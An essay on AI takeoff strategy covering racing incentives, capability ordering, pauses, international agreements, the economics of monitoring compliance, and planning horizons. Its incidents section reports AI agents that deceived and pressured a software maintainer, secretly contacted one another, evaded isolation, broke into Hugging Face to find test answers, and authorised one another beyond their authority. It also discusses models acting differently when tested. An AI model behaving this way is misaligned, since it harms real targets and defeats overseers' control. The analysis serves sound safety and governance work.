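In this invented example, a selfish company should stop alone only if the risk is above about 57%. A company that also counted the harm to everyone else would stop at a much lower risk. Rivalry can therefore keep companies racing at risks the public would not accept.

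Misuse adds a race between attackers and defenders of computer systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short time in which defenders may have an advantage because they can use the best AI first. The advantage shrinks as similar abilities become widely available. In that time, hospitals, banks and power companies have to hurry to fix weaknesses they have neglected for decades.

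### Jobs and public reasoning

Even moderately capable AI could cause serious political trouble. In a comment under *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a reader imagines a 2030 in which AI only doubles the speed of AI research and superintelligence is still ten years away. Cheap robots put huge numbers of people out of work. The government pays everyone a basic income, but people want their jobs back. The opposition proposes banning automation, and the ruling party lets it try, to prove that a ban won't work. The jobs don't return. Countries that still allow automation outbid this one for raw materials, wealthy people spend their time and money abroad, and research companies leave.

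The story assumes that one country bans automation and the rest do not, and a broader agreement might work better. But the story shows how both obvious responses could leave voters angrier. Mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and a government dealing with unrest can give less attention to AI safety.

Hobbhahn expects public debate to help little. In his scenario, most people know that AI is changing the world and resent having no say in it, but it changes so many things at once that they never unite behind one demand. Arguments about AI turn into older arguments about whether regulation harms innovation or whether the US is losing to China. People could be well informed about each incident and still not agree on what to do.

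### The order in which abilities arrive

The order of these troubles matters because each one changes the conditions under which people face the next. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible paths.

| Path | What happens first | The world that the most advanced AI enters | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | A breakthrough sets off rapid AI research, after only modest effects elsewhere | Much like today's, with the same institutions | People suddenly face superintelligence, perhaps outside anyone's control |
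| Turbocharged economy | AI agents take on larger and larger tasks in many industries | Richer and more experienced with AI, perhaps with different groups in power | Mass redundancies, secretive decisions by small elites, wars over new technology |
| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and coordinate | Better informed, if the tools deserve people's trust | AI misleads or manipulates many people at once |

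Of the three paths, the turbocharged economy would probably be the most turbulent before superintelligence, but people would get practice at handling AI agents by trial and error. On the silent path, nearly all the disruption comes at the end, when there is least time to learn from it. Forethought considers this path unusually dangerous, but also thinks it gets too much attention, partly because a world that has hardly changed is easier to picture.

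A plan that suits one path may be useless on another. For example, training today's officials makes sense if they will still be in charge when advanced AI arrives. That is likely on the silent path, but less likely if the economy has been transformed by then. Forethought thinks people might influence the order of events by investing more in AI that helps with decisions and coordination.

The economic figures for 2026 look most like the silent path, since AI research has sped up a great deal while employment and productivity have changed little. But a series of incidents has made the behaviour of unreleased models a public and political issue well before superintelligence.

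### Why a gradual takeoff could be the rougher kind

A gradual takeoff gives all the troubles described above time to happen, while an abrupt one might pass too quickly for mass unemployment or an arms race to develop. Many people still think a gradual takeoff is safer, because researchers could study weaker systems first and outsiders would have time to step in.

Gradual change also lacks an obvious moment to stop and check. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider, scientists examined whether it could create something that would destroy the Earth. In both cases, people could assess the risk before a single, identifiable event. If AI improves a little every month, each new system is only slightly riskier than one that caused no disaster, and people who keep warning about the risk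 begin to look alarmist.

Small risks also add up. Twenty steps that each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe have a combined risk of about 18%, compared with 10% for a single leap that carries a 10% risk. If people learn enough from the early steps to halve the average risk of each step, the total falls to just under 10%. A gradual takeoff is therefore likely to be safer only if people change their behaviour in response to what goes wrong.

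### The incidents of 2026

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had been running an exercise in which AI agents attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that the agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two in a single run. About a fifth of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used things that an earlier one had left for them.

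In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented an attack from succeeding. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as testers often did. A mistake in some runs also led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI could not be certain when they understood that their targets were real.

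OpenAI's problems began earlier and lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May research models that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. One team saw this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not know what it meant. Their repairs accidentally deleted the messages, and testing resumed. Within days the models restored contact. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a hacking test. OpenAI's monitoring issued an alert on July 19, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour.

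There is no sign that these agents wanted power. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. In many cases they kept attacking for days after finding the answer, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would mark it. Some agents refused to take part. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a second agent gave it permission without the authority to do so. OpenAI had monitors that would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but did not run them on these tests.

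Anthropic found four incidents in its own security tests, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment because Claude had been misinformed, but they are good evidence that careful organisations make simple mistakes when they test powerful systems quickly.

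### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, experts asked whether OpenAI had crossed one of its red lines. Fortune (2026) explained that the company's safety policy has a "Critical" level for models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human guidance. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires leading developers to have such a policy, but the promise to halt is voluntary.

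OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

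Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's next model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level. OpenAI released Astra that same month, with stronger safeguards.

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not do this. OpenAI stopped the run, and then all training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives October 1 as the end of the pause. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the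 restart in late October. By then OpenAI had barred all internet access when training its most advanced models.

### Lasting correction, or absorption?

Some changes look likely to last. AISI will now allow internet access in a test only if the testers can justify it, and it is building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. By August it had also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic had Claude examine 9.2 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the first four. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any leading reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models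 and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

OpenAI also learned to react faster. In the summer it took more than seven weeks to go from first sighting to alarm, while in September it stopped the run and paused the rest within a week. Prevention improved less. A month after the company announced stricter isolation, another model was online. Earlier, in July, OpenAI had described a similar case, in which an internal model kept looking for ways around its limits where previous models would have stopped and asked. The company withdrew the model, added controls and restored limited access, and IT Brief New Zealand reported no serious repeat. Each repair may well have fixed its intended weakness, but the next model found a different one.

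The incidents had much less effect on the overall pace. One pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. OpenAI released Astra within about ten weeks of the July alarm, although it had placed Astra in its highest risk category. This is close to the pattern in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, where the safeguards always seem good enough to justify the next system. Hobbhahn was too pessimistic in thinking it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily. But he was describing a later and tenser stage, with superintelligence perhaps months away, when a two-week pause could set a company back much further.

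Most of the corrections are also company policies, which the companies can relax. In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He reminded each of an earlier promise to stop if its systems became too dangerous, and threatened action in the Senate if they did not. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and has urged governments to act. A rule binding all the companies would be stronger evidence of correction than anything one company has done alone, because it would also change what each could expect from its rivals.

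It is harder to tell whether the models themselves have improved. When AISI published its report, it was still analysing why the agents had behaved as they did, and Anthropic planned its own assessment of the transcripts. OpenAI found that a model could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the hacking test if it ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. That is good evidence that the set-up matters, but not that the models' aims have changed. Better behaviour from newer models in such tests would not prove that either, because the models might recognise the test and act differently outside it.

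## Could the period be lengthened on purpose?

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were reactions to incidents, and neither lasted more than two weeks. Other people want to slow AI down deliberately and for much longer. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for this. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow the whole field.

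In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats restraint as one of three things that make advanced AI safer, alongside progress in safety research and better evaluation of risk. Restraint is useful mainly because it gives the other two more time, so its value depends on what people can do with that time.

### What a month is worth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if the time is used for alignment work (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He says a slowdown a few years ago would have helped little, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in revealing ways,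 so researchers can examine the faults they want to prevent.

AI can also do some of the safety research. If it makes this research five times as fast, an extra month during takeoff yields as much research as five extra months before it. A short delay during takeoff could therefore be worth more than a long one that came too early.

That calculation fails if the AI doing the research is misaligned and good at hiding it, because people would get five times as many results but could not trust them. It also fails if checking the results takes people as long as doing the work themselves. And a company that keeps improving its AI during the delay may gain little time, because the next model will be more capable when it arrives.

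Pausing late also means that people have to live with dangerous systems for longer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this drawback in a mathematical model of takeoff in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, some of the danger builds up with each month that a system of a given ability is in use, and the rest comes from training a stronger one. A month of safety research cuts both kinds of danger by about 8% at every later stage.

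Gan assumes that this figure stays the same throughout takeoff, so people learn no more from strong systems than from weak ones. In his main example, a leading country that pauses alone does best by pausing at the very start, when its systems are least dangerous and what it learns can protect it for longest. If takeoff is twice as slow, the best time to start the pause moves to about month 15 of 36. Amodei's case for acting now is compatible with either result, but the stronger claim that the latest months are the most valuable holds only if safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves.

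People also disagree about how much time would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. The US lead over China is much shorter than the many years needed, so he thinks a slowdown that long probably requires an international agreement.

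### A ten-year delay

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such an agreement in detail. Like *AI 2027*, it is a scenario, but it is subtitled *Plan A* because it describes what the group thinks should happen rather than what will happen. The group considers the plan plausible enough to aim for. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

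In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI keeps improving, more slowly than it could, until it matches the top human experts in 2035. Both countries then pause. They restart in 2040 and build superintelligence that year, ten years later than they would have without the agreement.

Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, so the countries do not have to trust each other. Companies may train AI only in audited data centres, and all AI research is public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, so no company or country is far ahead. The plan also includes a deliberate stand-off called mutually assured compute destruction, a name borrowed from nuclear deterrence.

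The interim period would be much longer than in *AI 2027*, including five years with AI at top-expert level. It would also be turbulent. In the scenario, the world gets "five centuries in five years" of scientific progress during the slowdown, which is a hundred times the normal pace and ten times the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect (a century in a decade). Given enough chips, AI at this level could also take over nearly all remote jobs. The plan delays superintelligence, but most of the upheaval that AI can cause before then would still happen.

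The AI Futures Project also has plans for less favourable circumstances. Plan S is a stricter international halt, which one of the scenario's authors says might be better than Plan A. Plan B is for a world in which negotiations fail and China seems determined to race regardless. The US would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. As of December, Lifland wanted AI companies to stop research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, with negotiations to follow.

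### Criticism of the plan

The AI Futures Project paid a consultant to criticise drafts of the scenario, and he published his remaining objections when it came out. He thinks it is hard to tell which parts the authors want and which they include only for realism. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand them control of the world in 2040. He thinks this is far too abrupt for most people to understand and consent to. He had advised the authors to remove every date after the agreement, because he thinks the pace from then on should depend on how the research goes and what citizens vote for.

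He also says that almost nobody wants five centuries of change in five years, including people who favour faster progress. He worries that if safety advocates present that as the optimistic outcome, anything slower may look politically impossible.

His second objection is that the plan focuses too much on a race with China. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries well before superintelligence, which would give their leaders domestic reasons to be cautious. Even at the height of the Cold War, Americans were preoccupied with civil rights and Vietnam, and the hardest competition with the Soviet Union was mostly confined to space. An agreement would be sturdier if it grew out of rules each country had already adopted at home, and one imposed from the top could help those in power gain more power.

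The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards this view. Within a month of the scenario's release, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into an international agreement. They think slower progress in the US would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

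The consultant's third objection is that *AI 2027* is too confident in a sharp takeoff. AI has passed one test after another without transforming the world to match, and he thinks anyone who predicts a sudden jump in AI's power should explain why this will change. He expects AI to take ten to twenty years to become about as important to a country's power as its armed forces. One of its authors replied that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is probably its most important real-world effect.

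That reply is strong on how quickly AI capabilities will advance but offers little evidence on how soon AI could run factories or govern. If the consultant is right about those, the interim period would be long even without an agreement, and the case for a five-year halt would be weaker. The two sides would still agree that governments need some ability to slow AI down, because neither can rule out the other's forecast.

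Readers of the launch announcement objected that although the plan puts strict controls on data centres, somebody might discover an algorithm so efficient that a superintelligence could run on modest hardware. One reader wanted to restrict what researchers may publish. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow progress in algorithms, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another reader pointed out that if both governments learned of such an algorithm, each could secretly use it.

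Plan A lets the supply of chips grow, and Gan's model suggests that this growth could end the agreement. One participant in the discussion, who had worked on the project for months, would restrict the supply instead, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

### How long an agreement could hold

Gan's takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to TED-AI (AI that matches the best human experts) and takes 18 months at full speed. The first half of his capability scale takes 15 months and the second half takes three, because better AI speeds up research and companies keep adding chips. He sets the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75% and places three-quarters of that risk in the last three months. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not Gan's own estimates.

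He then adds a second country, six months behind the first. If both race, the global chance of catastrophe is 80%. If both pause at the start and continue safety research, it falls to 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with 24 months and 2.3% with 36. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff, for example because it can then protect the whole world. If the other country's takeoff continues and stays just as dangerous, the risk is 99% with a race and still 79% with a 24-month pause.

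Such a pause also has to hold when countries are tempted to cheat. If the country that is behind secretly resumed its research at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader. That is twice its six-month lag, because it makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and respond.

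Both countries keep buying chips during the pause. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A country that starts cheating later can therefore go faster, even though neither country's AI has improved. The time it needs to overtake falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pause, and to 5.7 after two years.

Less time to respond means that countries need better monitoring. If inspectors would uncover cheating *m* times a month on average, and the cheat needs *w* months to overtake, then:

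Chance of catching the cheat in time = 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*)

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A country caught cheating in time gets 1.0, because the other country restarts and the race resumes. Complying is at least as good as cheating if the chance of being caught in time is 32% or more. That requires *m* to be at least 0.383 ÷ *w*, so the countries need more monitoring when they have less time to respond.

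Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the price Gan chose, 1.5 buys a monitoring level *m* of 0.056, which deters cheating only while the time to respond, *w*, is at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9, *w* is shorter than that, and the countries have no reason to renew the agreement.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
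|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries carry out the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The country behind has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

Each row changes only one thing. Cheaper monitoring by itself extends the agreement to month 31.8. That is in effect the whole of the planned 36 months, because a country that started cheating after that point could not overtake the other before the scheduled restart. Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous, and so more valuable to both countries.

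The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. For the agreement, he also assumes lower risks than in his takeoff model: a 10% chance of catastrophe under cooperation and 40% in a race. With the takeoff model's risks, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. It fails before then because a race would be so dangerous that a country would rather let its rival cheat than restart the race, and the rival knows this. If the 75% is replaced by 25%, the agreement lasts about three days, because countries have less to gain from avoiding a race.

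Gan also counts being overtaken as a defeat. But in his model, a country that overtakes the leader during the pause has no one left to learn from, and the original leader still reaches TED-AI first. Cheating is a serious threat only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

The model's mechanism is more reliable than its dates. If a pause stops research but not chip purchases, cheating gets faster over time, and an inspector who only compared the two countries' AI would see no change. In this model, an agreement that also froze the number of chips would keep the time to respond at 12 months. That supports the proposal to restrict the supply of chips, although a freeze would cost both countries a lot of income from AI.

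Plan A calls for a five-year pause, far longer than any agreement in the table, though it would begin at a later stage than the pause by Gan's countries. Public research and inspections should make monitoring easier, but letting many companies catch up makes the rivals more alike, which increases the monitoring needed. A country six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months at the start of the pause, and deterring that country would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

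China may already be closer to the US than the lagging country is to the leader in Gan's main example, where the lagging country's own research is equivalent to using 1.7% of the leader's computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one and argues that the US therefore has room to slow down. But that ratio gives China about 11% of American computing power. If Chinese researchers used it equally well, they would work at about a third of the American speed, and Gan's agreement would end somewhere between month 2.5 and month 8. A nine-to-one advantage may therefore be a comfortable lead in a race but still leave too little time to catch a country cheating on an agreement.

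### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of postponement

No such agreement exists yet, but Anthropic has begun to slow down slightly on its own. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and those countries would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

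On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He still regards a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to the details quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, no incident prompted the delay. It will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and its main purpose is to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft.

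When Lifland and his colleagues added this delay to their forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The numbers differ so much because they measure delays to different events. One training run starts six weeks later, but AI becomes dangerous only two to three days later, because that depends mostly on research, which Anthropic did not stop. Its researchers can keep finding better algorithms with the models they already have, then use those algorithms in January. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls such a stock of unused improvements an algorithmic overhang.

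During the six weeks, the company loses the help its new model would have given the researchers. Suppose the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one. Six weeks without it then sets research back by 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6% is invented, but the example shows how delaying a model by weeks can delay research by only days.

A complete halt to research can delay the end of takeoff by less than the length of the halt. In Gan's model, chips pile up during a pause and make research faster afterwards. A 12-month pause at the start delays TED-AI by about five months. After a 36-month pause, the whole takeoff takes 3.6 months instead of 18. People would enter the takeoff with far more safety knowledge, but they would have much less time to react if something went wrong.

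Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that measure, since the delay could cost Anthropic much of its lead. It may also make the next model safer, even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that safety can improve without delaying new capabilities. In its model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%.

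Anthropic's other measure is smaller but could have more effect. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to develop more capable AI. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with research late, so its successor also arrives late, and the delays add up.

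In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismisses 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

A limit on computing power would slow research more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their chips, subject to an independent audit, and move most of the chips now used for capability research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capability research. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, cutting that share to 15% would slow the company's research to a little under half its former speed.

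| Measure | Duration | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Six weeks, once | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Wait before using each new model in AI research | 14 days per model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| The same, as Amodei proposes for legislation | 60–90 days per model | About 2 months for full automation, 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
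| Cap of 15% on computing power for capability research | From January 2027 onwards | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project, so an error in its view of takeoff would affect them all. The estimates for waiting periods also assume that companies apply the wait throughout takeoff, and the 60–90 day estimate counts every small improvement as a new model. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a takeover. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A.

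If only one country adopts such rules, the type of rule may matter more than the length of the delay. Gan tested a rule that makes the leading country's researchers use an older model. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% for that country considered by itself, but it raises the global risk from 80% to 87% if the country's rival keeps racing. This is because the rule slows the leader most near the end of takeoff, so the rival catches up somewhat just when both countries' systems are most dangerous. A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader devotes 5% of its computing power to capability research and 25% to safety research throughout, the global risk falls to 41%.

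## How far ahead should preparation look?

People who want to reduce the risk of takeover have to choose their projects now, before they know whether anyone will slow AI down by ten years or three days. A project helps only from the time it is ready until the point of no return, when it becomes too late to change much. That point sets the preparation horizon, the date by which protective work must have had its effect.

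### A planning rule

Nobody knows the date, but a planner can weigh the possible ones. If a project does the same amount of good each year once it is ready, its value for any one date is:

Probability of that date × benefit per year × years between readiness and that date

If the project would be late, its value for that date is zero. Adding up the values for all the dates gives the project's expected value.

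In an invented example, the point of no return could come in year 2, 5 or 15. Project A, which tests existing AI systems for deception, is ready after one year and then yields 1 unit of benefit a year. Project B, which trains a new generation of government specialists, is ready after six years and then yields 3 units a year.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return in year 2 | 1 | 0 |
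| Point of no return in year 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Point of no return in year 15 | 14 | 27 |
| Expected value if the chances are 30%, 40% and 30% | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Expected value if the chances are 50%, 40% and 10% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Project B is better if year 15 has a 30% chance, and project A is better if it has a 10% chance. If the chances of years 2 and 5 stay in a ratio of three to four, the two projects are equally good when year 15 has a chance of about 17%.

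The median date alone can't show which project is better. With chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, the median is year 5. Someone who planned only for year 5 would choose A, because B would be worth nothing by then, even though B is worth a third more across the whole forecast. With chances of 40%, 50% and 10%, the median is still year 5, but A is better, by 3.8 units to 2.7. The average date misleads too. In the 30–40–30 forecast it is about year 7, when B would have produced only 3.3 units.

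*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, discusses Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches the top human experts. In March, Kokotajlo's most likely year for its arrival was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The probability of arrival was 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would not cover the other 65% of the probability.

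The rule has to change for work that must be in place at one critical moment, such as a tested way to shut down a dangerous AI, because being ready years earlier adds no value. Suppose A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 3, provided they are ready in time. Under the 30–40–30 forecast, A has an expected value of 1 and B only 0.9. A planner therefore needs to know both when the benefits start and whether they accumulate.

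### The case for short horizons

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Hobbhahn imagined an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and promised to follow his plan as long as it caused no more than three months' delay. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready and thought nobody had a good one. He argued that even people who expect AGI later should see more than a 10% chance of it arriving by 2027, which is enough to need a plan.

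Hobbhahn's own suggestions rely on existing methods, because two or three years is too short to count on a breakthrough. The main aim is to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research isn't secretly working against its developers. Companies would keep AI reasoning readable to people, monitor it closely, and build safeguards that hold even if the AI is hostile. They would also improve their security and learn much more about how AI deceives. Fundamental research gets a lower priority. Hobbhahn compares the plan to fitting a car with brakes, without yet considering airbags or seatbelts.

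One reader replied that the plan assumes governments will not react in time, so it leaves out work that would make the US government more likely to step in, or to act sensibly if it did. Hobbhahn said he would love to see someone write a version that includes this work. His assumption looks less likely to hold after the incidents of 2026, when a senator threatened AI companies with legislation.

In a reply to the forum version of *Broad Timelines*, one writer makes a more general case for short horizons. The writer gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The writer also argues that work aimed at early dates has more effect, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the danger is greater, and that planning for those dates is easier, because the world will have changed less. Such work usually stays useful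 if AI arrives late, while long-range work tends to be less useful if AI arrives early.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that people can switch from a short plan to a long one more easily than the reverse. If takeover is unlikely overall, much of the remaining danger may also lie in unusually early dates. He suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which the event has a 30% chance of having happened. He calls this very simplistic, and it shares the median's weakness of reducing the whole forecast to a single date.

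Giving early dates more weight in the sum is a better way to account for the extra value of early work. In the 30–40–30 forecast, A overtakes B if a unit of benefit is worth just over twice as much when the point of no return comes in year 2 or 5 as when it comes in year 15. A factor of two is easy to believe for a small field, so the case for short horizons does not depend on confidence that AI will arrive soon.

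### The case for a portfolio

Ord thinks experts disagree too much about when transformative AI will arrive for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He wants governments to do much more to prepare for an early date, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than just hedging against one.

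His example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its value. The same book would lose more than half its value under Kokotajlo's March forecast, and half under the forecast in the forum reply. These forecasts differ greatly on dates, but the value of a five-year project differs between them by a factor of only about two. The difference between a good project and a mediocre one can easily be larger than that.

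The discount should be somewhat bigger than Ord's figure, because the point of no return may come before AI is able to take over. A project that arrives late also has to suit the world at that time. Ord says that by 2035 there may be different leading AI companies, a strong Chinese chip industry and double-digit unemployment. Plans that depend on today's politicians or executives would lose much of their value.

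In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord responds to the case for short horizons. He accepts that early work is more neglected and more concrete, but he rejects the advice that everyone should do it. He argues that losing 20% or even 50% of a project's expected value matters little if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative. People also dread spending years on something that AI suddenly makes pointless, but Ord says that feeling like a "chump" afterwards wouldn't show that the choice had been wrong.

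Another reader of *Broad Timelines* argues that the field is not hedging well against early dates. If time is short, the reader says, researchers are less likely to solve alignment, so more people should be trying to slow AI down. The reader adds that research on AI's other problems rarely explains how to solve them quickly. These are fair criticisms of how people have hedged, but not of the portfolio approach, since a good portfolio would include work on slowing AI down.

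The strongest argument for a portfolio is that each additional project of the same kind adds less value. Suppose a second project of the same type adds only half as much as the first. In the 30–40–30 forecast, two B projects are worth about 12.2, while one of each type is worth 14.2. In the forecast that favours A, two A projects are worth about 5.3, while one of each is worth 6.2. The mixture is worth more in both forecasts, so a funder can choose it without settling the argument about dates. An individual can't do both jobs well and should usually specialise.

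Which dates a person should specialise in depends on what they can contribute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They estimate that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because very fast change makes it easier for a handful of people to seize power. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to be worth as much as work aimed at 2035 that reduces it by one point.

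Experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly meet that condition, because they can start today. Funders probably can't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within two years, so MacAskill and Taylor advise them to look towards 2035. They suggest even later dates for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover. They admit they might easily have reached different estimates on another day. Their advice about funders and researchers is more reliable than the numbers, because it depends on how fast each group can put resources to use.

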